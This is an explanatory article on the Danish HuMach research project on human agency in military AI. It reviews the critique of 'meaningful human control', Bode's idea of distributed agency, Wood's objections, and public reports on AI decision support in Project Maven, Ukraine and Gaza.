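# The HuMach project on human–machine interaction in military AI

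## The project, its people and its sister projects

HuMach is a research project at the University of Southern Denmark on how people and artificial intelligence work together in armed forces. Its full title is *Human-Machine Interaction: The Distributed Agency of Humans and Machines in Military AI*. Ingvild Bode, professor of international politics and director of the university's Center for War Studies, leads the team, which studies what happens to human agency when military personnel rely on AI systems. Human agency here means a person's ability to understand a situation, make choices and act on them while remaining responsible. The Independent Research Fund Denmark, a public body, funds the project from August 2024 to July 2028.

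Bode has also led AutoNorms and AutoPractices, two European-funded projects on related topics that involve several of the same people. Some publications that appear to come from HuMach formally belong to one of those two projects.

### Weapons, software and the law

Much of the public argument about AI in war has been about autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles in automatic mode is an old and fairly uncontroversial example. A drone that searches a town for people to attack would be much more troubling.

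AI decision support systems get less attention. They use AI to analyse data, make predictions or recommend actions to military decision-makers, but they don't fire weapons. Such a system might sift drone footage and intercepted calls, then give an officer a ranked list of suspected enemy positions, leaving the officer to decide what to do.

Both technologies matter most in targeting, the process by which armed forces choose what to attack and then attack it. Doctrine varies between countries, but generally a commander sets the objectives, and intelligence staff look for possible targets and try to identify them. Planners choose a weapon and estimate the likely harm to civilians, often with a lawyer's advice. Someone with the authority to do so approves or refuses the strike, a unit carries it out, and analysts assess the damage. Armed forces can use AI at almost any step, so the person who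 gives approval near the end may be judging a case that software largely assembled. This is why Bode, Huelss and colleagues, in a 2025 submission to the United Nations, asked for human oversight across the whole of targeting and not only at the moment of firing.

Diplomats and officers usually describe the human role in terms of a loop. With a person in the loop, the system applies force only after that person approves it. With a person on the loop, the system can act by itself while someone watches and can stop it. With people out of the loop, nobody can step in after activation. A weapon with a supervisor on the loop counts as autonomous under the definition above, since it will strike if the supervisor does nothing.

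The image of a human "in the loop" leaves out how good the human's decision is. Bode gave the example of air defence in an interview with Ruigrok (2026) for the European Research Council article *How AI is reshaping the rules of war*. The system identifies an object as a target, and the operator must answer yes or no, sometimes within ten seconds. Although the operator is in the loop, that is hardly enough time to check the identification independently. Bode doubts that approval under such conditions amounts to control, and HuMach grew out of this sort of doubt.

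The law gives the doubt some weight. Three rules of international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, govern attacks:

- Distinction: attackers must tell fighters and military objects apart from civilians and civilian objects, and may aim only at the former.
- Proportionality: nobody may launch an attack if the civilian harm they expect from it would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage they anticipate.
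- Precautions: those who plan or decide on an attack must do what is feasible to verify the target and limit civilian harm, and must call the attack off if it turns out to be unlawful.

The standard wording of all three rules is in a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Applying them requires judgement, especially about what counts as "excessive", for which no formula exists. A commander who approves a strike without the time or information to judge it is still bound by the rules but is much less able to follow them.

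### What the project set out to find

Bode starts from the view that military personnel increasingly work with AI systems and are mostly not being replaced by them. She described this growth in human–machine interaction, which ranges from reading an output to approving a strike, in an interview with Jørgensen (2023) for *Sapere Aude grant for Ingvild Bode*, the university's announcement of the grant. Her biggest concern was that states adopting the technology may not fully appreciate how it affects human agency.

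The Center for War Studies' *HuMach. Human-Machine Interaction* (2024), the official project page, lists three aims. One is to supply concepts for describing distributed agency, the capacity to decide and act that arises from people and machines interacting and does not belong to either alone. According to the page, scholars of international relations do not yet have adequate concepts for this.

Another aim is to find out how human–machine interaction affects deliberative space, the room that personnel have to question or assess an AI system's output. An analyst has a good deal of this space if they can open the original images, ask why the software flagged a building and send the case back, but very little if they see only a red dot and a countdown. Bode told Jørgensen that existing scholarship suggests that working with AI limits human agency, partly by affecting this space. The project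 therefore began with a hypothesis about the direction of the effect, and it is fair to ask whether its results could have contradicted that hypothesis.

The remaining aim is to work out what governance this requires, meaning the laws, policies, standards and training through which states and institutions direct the use of military AI.

The project page points to the responsible AI agenda for evidence. This is the approach of states that accept military AI and set principles for its use, such as reliability and accountability. The page also calls practices a "sensitising concept", a social science term for a loose guide to what a researcher should look for, rather than a variable with a fixed measure. The postdoctoral researcher Anna Nadibaidze described the task more specifically for AI Lund's online seminar *Conceptualizing the Human Role in Warfare* (2025). In her part of HuMach, she is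 investigating whether the responsible AI framework deals with the main problems of human–machine interaction and the distribution of agency.

The policy documents HuMach uses are good evidence of how governments picture the division of work between people and machines, but much weaker evidence of what operators do with a recommendation, and so of whether deliberative space exists in practice. The public description of HuMach mentions no experiments with soldiers and no observation inside headquarters. Such research is difficult in large part because access is hard to get, as AutoNorms had already shown.

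### Money, dates and people

HuMach is funded by a Sapere Aude grant, which the Danish fund gives to promising younger researchers so that they can lead a project and build a group. Jørgensen reported in November 2023 that Bode was one of 39 researchers to win the grant that year, and that she received DKK 5.8 million. That is about €780,000, roughly half of what AutoNorms received.

Sources disagree about when HuMach began. The project page gives its dates as 1 August 2024 to 31 July 2028, but the Center for War Studies' staff pages for two of its researchers, *Ingvild Bode* and *Anna Nadibaidze*, give August 2025 as the start. The earlier date is almost certainly right for the project as a whole. HuMach's social media account reported in January 2025 that the team had held its first meeting the previous October, at Northeastern University in Boston, and that Bode had launched the project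 there at a roundtable of the Center for International Affairs and World Cultures. The later date may mark when the two researchers moved over from AutoNorms, which ended in July 2025, but this is a guess.

Bode and Nadibaidze are the only members of the core team in Denmark whose roles are clear. Nadibaidze completed her doctorate on Russia's pursuit of AI at the same university in 2024, as part of AutoNorms. The team draws on political theory, security studies, international law and science and technology studies, which examines how technologies and societies shape each other.

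Four partners work with them from outside:

- Denise Garcia, a political scientist at Northeastern University
- Katherine Chandler of Georgetown University, in a personal capacity
- Anisa Heritage of the Royal Military Academy Sandhurst, where the British Army trains its officers, also in a personal capacity
- Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which studies arms and conflict

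Some of these people also help to shape the policies that HuMach studies. Garcia attended the September 2024 summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in Seoul as a member of a global commission linked to this series of international summits, according to Northeastern Global News (2024). Bode served the same commission as an expert, and the two represented HuMach at the commission's meeting in Abu Dhabi in May 2025. Bode has also told Ruigrok that she still hopes for binding international law on military AI. None of this is unusual in the field, and it gives researchers access to discussions they would not otherwise join. However, it means that HuMach's recommendations come from people with a declared position on regulation.

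### AutoNorms and AutoPractices

AutoNorms ran from August 2020 to July 2025 on a European Research Council grant of €1,499,759. It studied norms, meaning shared understandings of what counts as appropriate behaviour. Bode argued that norms emerge from what armed forces and manufacturers routinely do, as well as from states' public arguments at the UN and the treaties they write, which is the usual account in international relations. Her example is landmines, which armies used for decades before diplomats wrote a convention. In that time, soldiers came to regard them as normal. AutoNorms looked for the same process in the practices of China, Japan, Russia and the United States with autonomous and AI-based weapons.

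Most of that practice is secret, so the team had to study it indirectly. Its members observed UN meetings and talked to diplomats on the sidelines. They joined closed expert discussions under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear without revealing who said it. They also read company brochures and press releases, and compared military systems with similar civilian ones, whose technical documents are easier to obtain. Bode told Ruigrok that friendly-fire incidents involving air defence systems prompted more people to speak up and led to more published reports on how the systems operated. Researchers can learn a good deal about design and procedure from these methods, but less about how the systems are ordinarily used when nothing goes wrong.

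According to the University of Southern Denmark's research database, the project's central finding is that a norm is emerging under which a reduced form of human control over the use of force is accepted as "normal".

AutoPractices started from that finding, on the reasoning that if practices can make a bad norm, better practices might make a good one. It ran from June 2024 to December 2025 on a European Research Council "proof of concept" grant, which funds work to turn earlier research results into something usable. The plan was to map what designers, trainers and users of these systems currently do, hold three workshops with such people to agree on better practices, and publish the result as a toolkit. The project's official page, the Center for War Studies' *AutoPractices* (2024), lists its outside partners as Alexander Blanchard of SIPRI, Shimona Mohan of the UN Institute for Disarmament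 Research (in a personal capacity), and Ariel Conn, an expert member of the global commission.

HuMach differs from both in focus. AutoNorms studied how expectations between states change, with human control as the main case, and AutoPractices aimed to give practical advice. HuMach studies agency, specifically where the capacity to decide sits when a person and a machine produce a decision together, and how much of it the person can still exercise. The projects' topics overlap, though. Bode and Nadibaidze (2024) wrote about human–machine interaction and the responsible AI framework, which is very nearly HuMach's topic, in *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict* in April 2024. HuMach had not yet started, and they were writing as AutoNorms researchers.

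### Which project produced what

All three projects were running from August 2024 to July 2025. The Balsillie School, a Canadian institute that hosted Nadibaidze as a visiting scholar in autumn 2026, confirms in its profile *Anna Nadibaidze* that she worked on all three. Attributing a publication to one project therefore depends much more on its stated funding or publisher than on who wrote it.

The work on decision support systems belongs most clearly to AutoNorms. The 2024 review *Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision-Support Systems*, by Nadibaidze, Bode and Qiaochu Zhang, acknowledges funding from AutoNorms. The 2025 submission to the UN came from the AutoNorms team, whose other members were Hendrik Huelss and Guangyu Qiao-Franco.

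AutoPractices produced the practical guidance. *Map of Practices* (Nadibaidze and Bode, 2025), its survey of current practice, came out in September 2025. Two articles followed in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology* that December. Bode, Nadibaidze, Tom Watts and Zhang wrote about threats to human agency across a system's lifecycle, from design and testing to use, review and retirement. Conn and Bode wrote about responsibility in the early stages. The European Union's record of the project, CORDIS's *Governing AI Technologies in Weapon Systems from the Bottom Up*, lists both as AutoPractices publications. The last major product was the toolkit, *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (AutoPractices Project, 2026), published in January 2026, just after the grant ended. Bode (2026) cited it that June in remarks at UN discussions in Geneva.

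In January 2025 the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, published Bode's policy brief *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*. HuMach's account announced it as the work of "HuMach's" Bode, while the author's note in the brief lists AutoNorms and AutoPractices as well as HuMach.

The work under HuMach's name alone is more modest. In February 2025 the account announced the project's first blog post, in which Nadibaidze argued that "meaningful human control", the demand that people have a real and not merely formal say over the use of force, has limits as a concept and that researchers should examine human agency. She took up the same argument in an AI Lund seminar in March. That summer Bode gave a keynote lecture at a workshop at Utrecht University and presented a paper there, "Control and Human Agency in the Debate on Military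 Applications of AI", written with Nadibaidze and Blanchard. All of this early work is conceptual and falls under the first of HuMach's three aims.

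## From human control to distributed agency

Much of HuMach's theory began as a criticism of meaningful human control. The phrase entered the debate on autonomous weapons in 2013, when Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British campaign group, urged the UK government to regulate these weapons. Moyes wanted people to have meaningful control over "individual attacks" but said little about what would make control meaningful. Wood (2026) traces this history in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* and notes that scholars were still complaining about the missing detail five years later. The idea spread anyway, and the UN's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons now prefers "context-appropriate human judgment and control", which Wood regards as the same idea reworded. Bode (2025) counts a sufficient level of human control among the field's recognised governance principles.

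Bode objects to how governments usually try to satisfy the principle, not to the principle itself. They usually keep a person in or on the loop. In the January 2025 policy brief, Bode argues that this person may be merely "ornamental", reassuring everyone without changing anything. A rule that requires a human can be met even if that human is untrained, tired or unable to follow what the machine is doing. It also draws attention to the last step of an attack and away from the people who prepared the data months earlier. The result is nominal human control, in which a person appears to be in charge but lacks the time, information or mental capacity to judge.

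### Two studies of weapons already in use

Bode formed this view partly through research with Tom Watts on weapons that armed forces already had. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, catalogued 28 air defence systems and analysed some of their worst failures, including the shooting down of an Iran Air passenger jet in 1988 and of a Ukrainian airliner over Iran in January 2020. The research was part of AutoNorms, as Watts explained to the British parliament in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*. Air defence systems suited the research because they already have automated features and are widely used. Drone Wars UK, which co-published the report, cites an estimate that 89 states use them in its summary, *Meaning-less human control* (2021).

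Conn and Bode (2025) conclude in *Establishing human responsibility and accountability at early stages of the lifecycle* that even the automation in these older systems limits the control an operator has at the moment of use. In the university's summary of the air defence report, Bode (2021) says that automation has gradually reduced meaningful human control in particular situations over decades of development, testing and use.

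The accidents show that disastrous errors can happen even when an operator is present. They are not evidence of how often operators catch errors, because nobody holds an inquiry when an officer correctly decides not to fire on an airliner.

The pair's 2023 report, *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, examines drones that circle over an area until they find a target and then crash into it. Bode draws on it in the brief to point out that some of these weapons already use AI to recognise targets, generally through computer vision. Operators usually approve each strike, but some of the munitions appear to be capable of striking without approval.

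### Why Bode moved from control to agency

Bode offers "agency" as a wider term than "control", which suggests one person directing one machine. Soldiers who use a motor to aim a gun have delegated a movement, but when software sorts intercepted calls and marks some as suspicious, people and machines share part of the thinking. Asking whether the officer who reads the results controls the software leaves out most of how that thinking is shared.

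Bode's definition of human agency in the brief draws on two scholars. The anthropologist Laura Ahearn describes agency as "the socioculturally mediated capacity to act", which means that training, rank and habit shape what people are able to do. The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt ties agency to making choices through reason.

According to Bode, American and British military thinking mostly starts instead from the different strengths of humans and machines. A 2018 British Ministry of Defence paper divides tasks according to what each does best. A US Army official hoped for formations that could do more than the sum of their human and robotic parts. System designers have worked from lists of such strengths since at least the 1970s. The approach is appealing because computers can do tedious work, such as going through ten thousand images, while people decide what matters.

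Bode sides with automation researchers, among them Sidney Dekker and David Woods, who object that such lists treat strengths and weaknesses as fixed. An analyst who no longer has to search the images does not simply get better at judging them. People who only watch for rare machine errors tend to do it badly, a weakness that was on neither list. Bode made the same case in an April 2025 lecture. Its abstract, *Human-Machine Interaction and the Exercise of Human Agency in the Military Domain* (University of Southern Denmark, 2025), rejects the idea that teaming gives armed forces the "best of both worlds", because working with AI also changes people's decisions in unintended ways.

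The evidence about military thinking comes only from two countries' public statements, and Bode says it is unclear whether other armed forces think alike. The British paper is less simplistic than the "better at" label suggests. It discusses the limits of human mental capacity, though it treats them as manageable through good design that varies how much control the operator has.

### Distributed agency and its spectrum

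The alternative comes from actor-network theory, an approach in science and technology studies that describes social life as networks of people and things. Its term "actant" covers "whoever or whatever takes part in the process". For example, a speed bump slows traffic much as a police officer would, so an explanation of why cars slow down there has to include the bump. Bode adds a stronger claim, taken from the theorist Karen Barad, that agency lies in the relations between people and things and in what they do together, rather than in the people or things themselves.

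In targeting, this means that a staff and its software form one system with its own abilities and blind spots. The software lets people search more data than they could ever read, but its output lacks the context they need to understand human behaviour. The software's part in the system is also partly human, because designers built their own priorities into it and other people labelled the data it learned from.

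Bode draws distributed agency as a line from human agency to machine agency, with five unnamed practices, P1 to P5, spread along it. These practices, or ways of working, differ in how much room they leave for human and machine agency.

Suppose intelligence teams in different headquarters must each find out whether a farm building hides a rocket launcher. They use the same software, with the same data and error rate, and an officer must approve any strike. In one headquarters, the team has forty minutes. The software marks the building, shows two others that fit the intercepted signal nearly as well, and lists the evidence for each. Analysts open the drone footage, notice the heat source might be a grain dryer, and ask for another pass from a different angle. They phone a unit that drove past that morning.

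In another headquarters, the officer has forty seconds to decide on a recommendation. The screen shows one building, a score of 87 and two buttons, and eleven more recommendations are waiting. The footage is on a different network and nobody is free to ring the unit on the ground, so the officer can refuse only on a hunch.

Both officers are in the loop and the machine is the same, but the first practice would lie towards the human end of Bode's line and the second towards the machine end.

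### What pushes practice towards the machine

According to Bode, several pressures make the forty-second version more likely. Among the best documented is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement and so miss its errors, which grows stronger under stress. It could also affect the unhurried team, whose analysts may spend their forty minutes confirming the software's ranking if they see it first.

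Data overload can weaken human control even when nobody makes an error of judgement. Satellites and other sensors produce more data than any staff can read, so armed forces use software to sort through it, and nobody can then check the software's selection against all the data.

Speed has a similar effect, because an army that wants to fight at machine pace will come to see human thought as a delay. Bode writes that the few seconds available in air defence make any critical assessment of a target impossible. That may be too strong for a trained crew facing a familiar type of missile, and the alternative to a hasty decision may be no defence at all. The point is a stronger objection to attacking buildings at the same speed, since a building rarely poses a threat that must be met within seconds.

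Networks can make these problems worse. In Project Convergence, a US Army programme of experiments with soldiers, robots and AI, one person may have to control several platforms at once, and these may in turn rely on the output of other systems. A program can then present an officer with an identification as certain when the system that supplied it was unsure. Bode's brief draws conclusions about war from the findings of other research and contains no new observations of soldiers at work.

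Bode expects both operational and deeper moral consequences. Armed forces that count on a simple gain in performance may also get new kinds of failure. Following the political theorists Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz, Bode argues that when killing becomes a routine of processing outputs, it reduces moral agency, the capacity to judge right and wrong while keeping responsibility for what one does, and that the people under attack lose moral agency too. Meanwhile, the officer who pressed the button remains the obvious person to blame, a position the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact.

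International law addresses people, so distributed agency makes its rules on attacks harder to follow and may leave it unclear whom to prosecute after an unlawful strike. Calling agency "distributed" does not solve this and could even give officers a defence, since each could say that the decision arose somewhere between the staff and the system. Bode insists that the concept does not weaken the need for high-quality human judgement, and mentions proposals to share responsibility among the people who design and use a system, but does not develop one.

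### Looking for responsible people earlier

Bode, Nadibaidze and colleagues (2025) argue in *Ensuring the exercise of human agency in AI-based military systems* that armed forces cannot secure human agency in the final steps of targeting alone, and must build it in throughout a system's lifecycle, from before development begins until the review after use. The researchers identify twelve technical, ethical, legal and strategic concerns across that lifecycle. They acknowledge funding from AutoNorms, although the EU's record lists the article under AutoPractices.

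The same journal, *Ethics and Information Technology*, published the article by Conn and Bode on the same day, 6 October 2025. It sets out the stages one by one, using a framework that both had helped to write for the standards association of the IEEE, an engineers' professional body:

1. Before development: identifying legal and ethical concerns, then deciding why the military wants the system and what it must do
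2. Research and development
3. Procurement and acquisition
4. Testing, evaluation, verification and validation
5. Education, training and fitting the system to its users
6. Political and strategic decisions
7. Command and control of operations
8. Tactical use
9. Review, reuse or retirement

People have the clearest control near the top of this list, when they have months rather than seconds to think. Even there, Conn and Bode point out, some AI developers at the first stage may not expect their program to end up in a weapon. In testing, Conn and Bode want developers to flag any system that seems to turn its users into button pushers. At the fifth stage, the questions are practical, such as whether users can keep up with the data and know the system's limits. If not, and something goes wrong, it may be unreasonable to hold the operator or even the commander accountable, and responsibility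 may belong with people involved at earlier stages.

The order matters because, as Bode told Ruigrok, there are limits to what anyone can change once a system is in use. For the use stage, Bode recommended in June 2026 that armed forces keep records to share concerns and known risks across the chain of command. These measures can help the officer but cannot replace the officer's judgement, because a designer who makes sure that the screen shows the drone footage still cannot weigh the civilian harm from a strike that nobody has planned yet.

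### Problems with the spectrum

Bode's line from human to machine agency fits awkwardly with the theory behind it. If agency arises in the relations between people and machines, neither side has a share of its own, yet the line seems to measure such shares. It also implies that one side gains what the other loses. In the forty-minute case, the software does a great deal and the analysts judge better because of it. A single line cannot show that both contributions have grown.

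The two ends of the line also rest on different definitions of agency. Human agency means choosing through reason, while a machine qualifies as an actant by taking part in a process. Targeting software probably has no agency under the first definition, while even a paper map has it under the second. Moving along the line therefore doesn't transfer one thing from people to machines. Bode's usage varies. Conn and Bode warn against wording that suggests a system simply has agency, because it hides the people who made the decisions, but in the brief Bode writes of the "substantive agency of AI technologies".

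The most practical difficulty is the lack of a measure of agency. Bode recommends that armed forces map their practices on the spectrum and watch where the balance is moving. The two headquarters above are easy to rank because every difference between them favours the same one. But if one officer has forty minutes, a single option and no footage, and another has two minutes, three options and all the footage, the brief gives no way to tell which has more agency. This is a serious gap for a project that began by expecting AI to limit human agency, because it is hard to say what result would count against that expectation.

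Bode partly answers this by presenting the contrasts between humans and machines as ideal types, deliberately simplified models that help researchers describe messier cases. The human type has common sense, judges by context and tends to see minds in machines. The machine type looks at details, misses the big picture and cannot say "I don't know". Bode adds that distributed agency has to be understood beyond these contrasts. Conn and Bode treat the scale from manual control to full autonomy in the same way, and observe that almost no real weapon is at either end.

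This answers the complaint about shares fairly well, since the ends of the line need not exist. It answers the other complaints less well, because an ideal type still has to specify which features to compare, and Bode's features come close to the lists of fixed strengths and weaknesses that the brief rejects. One of them is already out of date, since current language models do sometimes decline to answer, though how often varies widely.

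A more workable version might measure deliberative space directly instead of treating machine agency as a quantity. Researchers could record the time available, the alternatives shown on screen and the sources staff can consult. They could also count how often staff reject recommendations that testers have deliberately made wrong. A high rejection rate under realistic pressure would be evidence against Bode's argument.

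### Wood's objection

Nathan Wood, a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, rejects the idea of machine agency. In Wood's view, machines execute processes, and it is a philosophical mistake to say that they decide anything. In an article published online in *Ethics and Information Technology* in November 2025, Wood argues that people can keep meaningful control even of a weapon that nobody can guide or stop after launch.

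One of Wood's examples is an anti-tank weapon that finds targets by radar, sound and ground vibration. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. A competent commander therefore keeps it away from farms and building sites, or uses it at night, and limits where and for how long it can operate. The commander exercises control through these restrictions rather than over each shot. A commander who wants every armoured vehicle in one grid square destroyed has willed each hit, and Wood calls the weapon "will-extending". If it strikes a bulldozer, the commander took that risk knowingly, like a soldier who throws a grenade into a building. Requiring live control over every attack would also rule out anti-missile systems that few people object to.

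Wood's argument applies only if users understand the weapon and act in good faith, and it excludes systems that keep learning in the field.

Wood is more critical of decision support systems, calling them the archetype of "will-offloading" because the machine gives its recommendation first and so frames the person's thinking. Someone who simply defers to the system is no longer acting as an agent, even if they have the final say over every strike. Wood thinks better design and training can reduce the problem. But the argument still reverses the usual ranking of dangers, because a weapon with nobody in the loop may be under firmer human control than a strike that an officer personally approved.

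Bode and Wood would thus agree about the officer with forty seconds, but Wood reaches that view without distributed agency, which weakens the case for needing the concept, though not the diagnosis. They disagree about the weapon outside the loop, where Wood's idea of control requires little. Wood maintains that someone who fires blindly into the air still has meaningful control of the gun and is merely using it criminally. Control of that kind connects a death to a responsible person, but it gives nobody the chance to notice that refugees on tractors have entered the grid square. The legal duty to call off an unlawful attack is of little use if nobody can notice such a change. Wood answers that long-range artillery and fire-and-forget missiles have the same defect, and that a longer gap between launch and impact calls for more precautions. That is persuasive for a shell that is in the air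 for a minute, but less so for a weapon that searches for an hour.

Bode's point about networks raises a harder problem. As Wood describes it, the commander exercises control only by choosing the place, time and type of target before launch. If the commander chose a grid square because decision support software reported tanks there, and had forty seconds to accept the report, then the weapon carries out a decision that the commander had already left to the software.

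## What public reports from three wars show

In *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) gathered the public evidence available by September 2024 on how militaries use these systems. They drew on academic work, policy papers, press reports, statements by governments and companies, and what they had heard at meetings such as the REAIM summits. Their three main cases are the American Project Maven, the war in Ukraine and the war in Gaza. AutoNorms funded the work.

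The researchers acknowledge that they could not verify the accounts independently, often could not tell what technology a system contained, and found it hard to determine the system's role in a particular strike. They chose the cases partly because so much had been published about them. Like the air defence accidents, such cases can show that a problem exists but not how common it is. In Project Ploughshares' *Q&A* in 2025, Nadibaidze repeated the caution about unverified reports but thought the reports still showed some general trends, including faster decisions and too much trust in outputs.

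The review sorts decision support systems into three types:

- Description and analysis: the system collects and presents data about the past, such as a map of vehicles seen that morning.
- Prediction and extrapolation: it uses patterns in old data to estimate what is likely, such as whether a person belongs to an armed group.
- Prescription: it recommends an action, such as which gun should fire at which target.

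One system can do all three. The types are useful because they leave different amounts of thinking to the officer, but the researchers apply them inconsistently. They class Skynet, an American program that scored Pakistani phone users as possible terrorist couriers, as partly predictive. Their summary table lists Lavender, an Israeli system that scores people in much the same way, only under description and target identification.

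### Project Maven

The US Department of Defense set up Maven in 2017 to search drone video automatically, because it had far more footage than people could watch. The current version, the Maven Smart System, shows satellite images, drone video, infrared readings and location data on one screen. Yellow boxes mark possible targets, and blue boxes mark places that forces must not strike.

Schuyler Moore, an official at US Central Command, told Bloomberg that Maven had helped find targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024. Moore stressed that people had checked the recommendations and made the decisions. The statement is good evidence that the software contributes to real strikes, but it doesn't show how thorough the checks were.

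Another Bloomberg interview comes closer to that. A senior targeting officer said it was possible to sign off 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it, which is 45 seconds per target instead of two minutes. The officer described the work as "Accept. Accept. Accept." The pace with Maven is close to that of the forty-second headquarters, but it is one person's estimate, and the pace without Maven was already fast. Signing off is also only one step, and other staff may have spent hours on each target beforehand.

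Speed would matter less if the system were very accurate, but Maven could correctly identify a tank only 60% of the time, and 30% on a cloudy or snowy day. Analysts at the army's XVIII Airborne Corps could do so 84% of the time. Engineers call such a system brittle, meaning that its performance falls when conditions differ from those in its training data. The figures do not show how often Maven mistook something else for a tank, an error more likely to kill civilians than missing a tank.

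Frank Whitworth, director of the US agency that analyses satellite imagery, said in May 2024 that its models matched or exceeded human performance. Whitworth and the corps may have been referring to different models or tests, and figures from early 2024 are a poor guide to what Maven can do now. Not everyone who uses Maven trusts it too much. One targeting official told Bloomberg that relying on it fully would be faster but would introduce errors.

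Maven has since become far more important. *Beyond Targeting*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports that 20 people using Maven in 2022 did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026). A Pentagon official put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In October the Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

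The Pentagon's AI chief also said that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" other data systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). That is convenient for users, but it may leave an officer with fewer separate tools for checking a doubtful result.

Most of this year's growth followed the start of the American campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. At the conference that Harper covered, the AI chief said Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Officials said the software identified priority targets and helped choose weapons (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). Admiral Brad Cooper insisted in March that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. Nobody has published how many officers shared those decisions, so it is impossible to work out how long each decision took.

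On the first day of the campaign, a strike hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them pupils. Klare cites a *New York Times* report that an ongoing American investigation had found the United States responsible. According to Air Force Times, the school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base and had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall separated the two sometime between 2013 and 2016. More than 120 members of Congress asked the Pentagon whether Maven or other AI had identified the school as a target.

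The letter is not evidence that it had, since an out-of-date map can also mislead a staff that uses no AI. But the school had its own website, and a team is more likely to find it in forty minutes than in forty seconds.

### Ukraine and Russia

Ukraine's forces use a patchwork of tools, some of them built by volunteers. The review describes five:

- MetaConstellation, from the American company Palantir, combines commercial satellite images, heat readings and drone footage. Commanders can ask to see a given place at a given time.
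- Kropyva, which a volunteer group made in 2014, runs on a tablet. A scout enters a target's coordinates, and the app sends them to the nearest artillery battery and helps with the firing calculations. Between 90% and 95% of Ukrainian gunners reportedly use it.
- GIS Arta shares enemy positions and assigns fire missions to guns.
- Griselda gathers reports from drones, satellites, social media and hacked databases. A Ukrainian minister said it passes information on within 28 seconds.
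- Delta, which the defence ministry built with NATO partners, gives commanders a live map for planning attacks.

Some of these tools may not be AI. Calculating where a shell will land requires physics but not machine learning, and one expert called such tools "traditional software". Nadibaidze and colleagues acknowledge the uncertainty, but it is awkward for their review because they define AI as software that learns from data and say they are not reviewing ordinary automation.

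Palantir's role is also hard to judge. Its chief executive said the company's software was responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine, but he has a commercial interest in that claim. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, complain that journalists often seem to repeat Palantir's marketing without scrutiny.

In a 2024 study, Vitaliy Goncharuk wrote that in practice only two to five seconds pass between identifying a target and engaging it in Ukraine. Human approval then risks becoming a formality. The review does not link this figure to any of the five tools. Two to five seconds can hardly cover the whole process if Griselda alone takes 28 seconds to deliver a report. The figure probably refers to the last moments of an attack, perhaps by a drone that has just spotted a vehicle.

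Wood and colleagues report that by 2025 Ukrainian firms were advertising "last mile" modules, which let a drone finish its attack after jamming has cut the link to its operator. A person may still have chosen the target, but can no longer call off the attack.

Much less is known about Russia. State media have described Acacia-M, which sends commanders live data about the battlefield, and Bylina, which finds enemy radars and radios and works out how to jam them, possibly without an operator. Reports of Russia using and losing Bylina systems in Ukraine began in October 2023. It is unclear whether the army can use the Acacia systems effectively.

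### Gaza

Israeli officers called the May 2021 fighting in Gaza "the first AI war". In December 2022 the chief of staff, Aviv Kochavi, said a new targeting division could find as many targets in a month as the military had once found in a year. After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, reports described three systems. Gospel marks buildings as targets. Lavender scores Gaza's 2.3 million residents from 1 to 100 on how likely each is to be an active member of the military wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Where's Daddy tracks the phones of people on target lists and shows when they have entered their homes.

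The systems can work in sequence, so if Lavender wrongly identifies someone as a target, the systems that follow can supply an address and a time for a strike. The military says it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war, almost 430 a day.

Most details of how staff used Lavender come from the journalist Yuval Abraham's reporting for +972 Magazine and its partner Local Call. His anonymous sources said that intelligence staff checked samples of Lavender's list for about two weeks, found them 90% accurate, and then stopped checking and treated the list as "an order". The sources also said that personnel spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to make sure that the target was a man.

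If the 90% accuracy rate held for the whole list, Lavender wrongly marked 3,700 of the 37,000 people *The Guardian* reported it had identified. The true error rate could be higher, because nobody outside the military knows what the checkers counted as correct. If they compared Lavender's results with the same kind of phone data it had used, they would have missed some of its errors.

Skynet made such an error when it gave a high score to Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. His travel and calls resembled a courier's because his job was to meet contacts in the same regions. A 20-second check that the target was male would not have caught the error.

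The Israeli military replied in June 2024 that Gospel and Lavender were "merely tools" for cross-referencing intelligence and that human analysts always identified the targets. The two accounts conflict on whether staff were free to disagree with the list. They conflict less than they seem to on who identified the targets, since an analyst who glances at a name and accepts it has formally identified a target.

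Israeli officials have confirmed that the military uses AI to find targets, and the pace of attack is documented. But the 90% and 20-second figures, and the claim that sample checks ended, rest largely on one outlet's unnamed sources, and *The Guardian*'s coverage drew on the same interviews. Those sources had inside knowledge and took risks to speak, so their account deserves weight, but it is not measured data. In February 2026, Wood and colleagues noted that information on Lavender still came primarily from reporters' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts.

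The review's summary table describes Lavender's targets as "double-checked by humans", although the text reports that the checks lapsed. The review also cites a UN report on Syria for its figure of 742 people killed in their homes in Gaza in 2014.

### Software and the rules around it

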